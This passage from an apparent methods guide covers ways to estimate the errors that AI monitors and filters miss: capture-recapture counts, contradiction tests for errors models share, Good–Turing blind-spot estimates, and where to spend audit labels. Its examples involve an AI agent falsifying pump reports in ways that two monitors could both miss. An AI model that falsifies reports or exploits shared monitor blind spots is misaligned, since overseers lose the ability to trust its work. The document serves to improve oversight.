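For the pump reports, the script that recomputes results from the raw readings could serve as the second source. The script and the language model each find 700 of the 1,000 falsifications, with 460 in common, so the formula gives 1,065. This estimate is slightly too high because their errors are negatively correlated. A team that compares two language models should expect the estimate to be too low and treat it as a minimum.

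### Methods that need no labels

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) look for contradictions. They give two models a pair of opposite statements, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, and ask about each statement separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. Researchers can detect this without knowing which statement is false.

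In their illustration, both models accept the false statement in ten of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs they also accept the true one, so the contradictions prove a shared error rate of at least 6%. The other four involve a consistent mistake, in which a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. Without labels, this looks the same as a correct answer.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on four datasets with known answers. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both statements in each pair, the range was 5% to 77%. They also proved that, without labels, the only upper limit on shared error is the fraction of pairs in which both models accept the same statement. That fraction was usually well over half, so the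 limit is almost useless to a team.

A team could ask each of two monitors whether an agent falsified its report and, separately, whether the report is honest. If neither monitor sees anything wrong with an odd averaging period, both will answer no to the first question and yes to the second, so the answers won't contradict each other. The method reveals least about models trained to answer such pairs consistently, and a good monitor may well be one of these.

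Gorbett and colleagues also used labels to train a classifier that takes statements both models accept and ranks them by how likely they are to be false. In the top tenth of its ranking, 31% to 48% of statements were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random sample. Its AUC fell from 0.82 to about 0.65 on datasets it had not trained on, so it would be more useful for finding more examples of a known blind spot than for finding a new one.

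*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures how much of a system's use falls into situations with few examples in the data. It estimates the share that falls into situations with no examples using the Good–Turing formula, which divides the number of situations seen exactly once by the sample size. If 50 kinds of task each appear once among 1,000 transcripts, about 5% of future transcripts will involve a kind of task the team has never seen.

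The estimated share of use with too few examples depends on how finely the team divides situations. In data from wearable motion sensors, Pal and colleagues first distinguished 14 activities. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44 situations, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The estimate rose each time, though the data had not changed. When they divided a second set of sensor data even more finely, they estimated that about 95% of use fell in situations with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, which is unsurprising with so few admissions and so many possible diagnoses.

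Thin coverage is also different from error, because a monitor may handle a rare situation well or fail consistently on a common one. If the team applies the formula to filtered data, the estimate will not count any kind of positive that the filter always discards, because no examples of it remain in the data. The method is more useful for choosing which unfiltered transcripts to read first.

### Where to spend the labels

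A team that checks only what a classifier flags can overlook the cases it misses, as an audit of AI-labelled job advertisements shows. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a small language model label 35,618 LinkedIn postings as remote or not, then used the labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. About 95% of the postings it flagged were remote according to their text, so a check of those postings would have found few errors. But the model missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. Remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than others using the model's labels, and about 15% more after correction.

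In the first 350 postings that Farahat audited, misses accounted for 91% of the bias in the pay estimate, with a 90% interval of 58% to 99%. This is their share of the bias, not of the labelling errors. They contributed so much partly because they were systematic. The model tended to miss long postings that mentioned remote work only once, and those jobs paid more. If it had missed the same number at random, the bias would have been about a third as large.

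Misses aren't always the main source of bias. Farahat added a rule that treated postings with no location beyond "United States" as remote, which recovered many of the misses and reduced their share of the bias to about half. A team therefore needs a pilot sample of both flagged and unflagged cases before it decides where to use the rest of its labels.

Farahat recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 records, followed by a second round that concentrates on large groups and on groups where the labels vary most. If the pilot finds no errors in a group, the calculation for the second round uses the rule-of-three limit as that group's error rate instead of zero. Suppose a team has 10,000 unflagged transcripts with middling suspicion scores and 90,000 with low ones. It labels 100 from each group and finds five misses in the first and none in the second. Using zero would put the whole second round in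 the first group, but using the rule-of-three limit of 3% puts about 88% of it in the low-scoring group, where a shared blind spot would be.

The labellers should not see what the filter or the monitor decided. In Farahat's study, a reader judged which jobs were remote, and those judgements tracked pay about three times as steeply when the reader could see the salaries as when they were hidden. The evidence for that difference was not conclusive, but hiding the decisions takes almost no effort.

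A team that can produce about 500 careful labels could start by saving the examples it discards and running both detectors on the whole unfiltered batch. It should settle as many cases as possible by running code, which uses none of the 500 labels. It could then label about 300 randomly chosen cases from the remaining discards, using the agents' instructions or other evidence that the filter lacked. If the team is filtering a model dataset, it should sample the kept examples instead.

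After that, the team could plant about 50 positives of each kind the audit found, along with any others its staff can devise, and use the remaining 200 labels on the groups where the pilot left the most uncertainty. It can look for contradictions and calculate overlaps at any stage, since neither takes many labels, but it should act only on bad results from these checks. Random sampling of deployed traffic can wait until the team has many more labels, because if one item in 10,000 is a missed positive, a sample of 500 would probably contain none.
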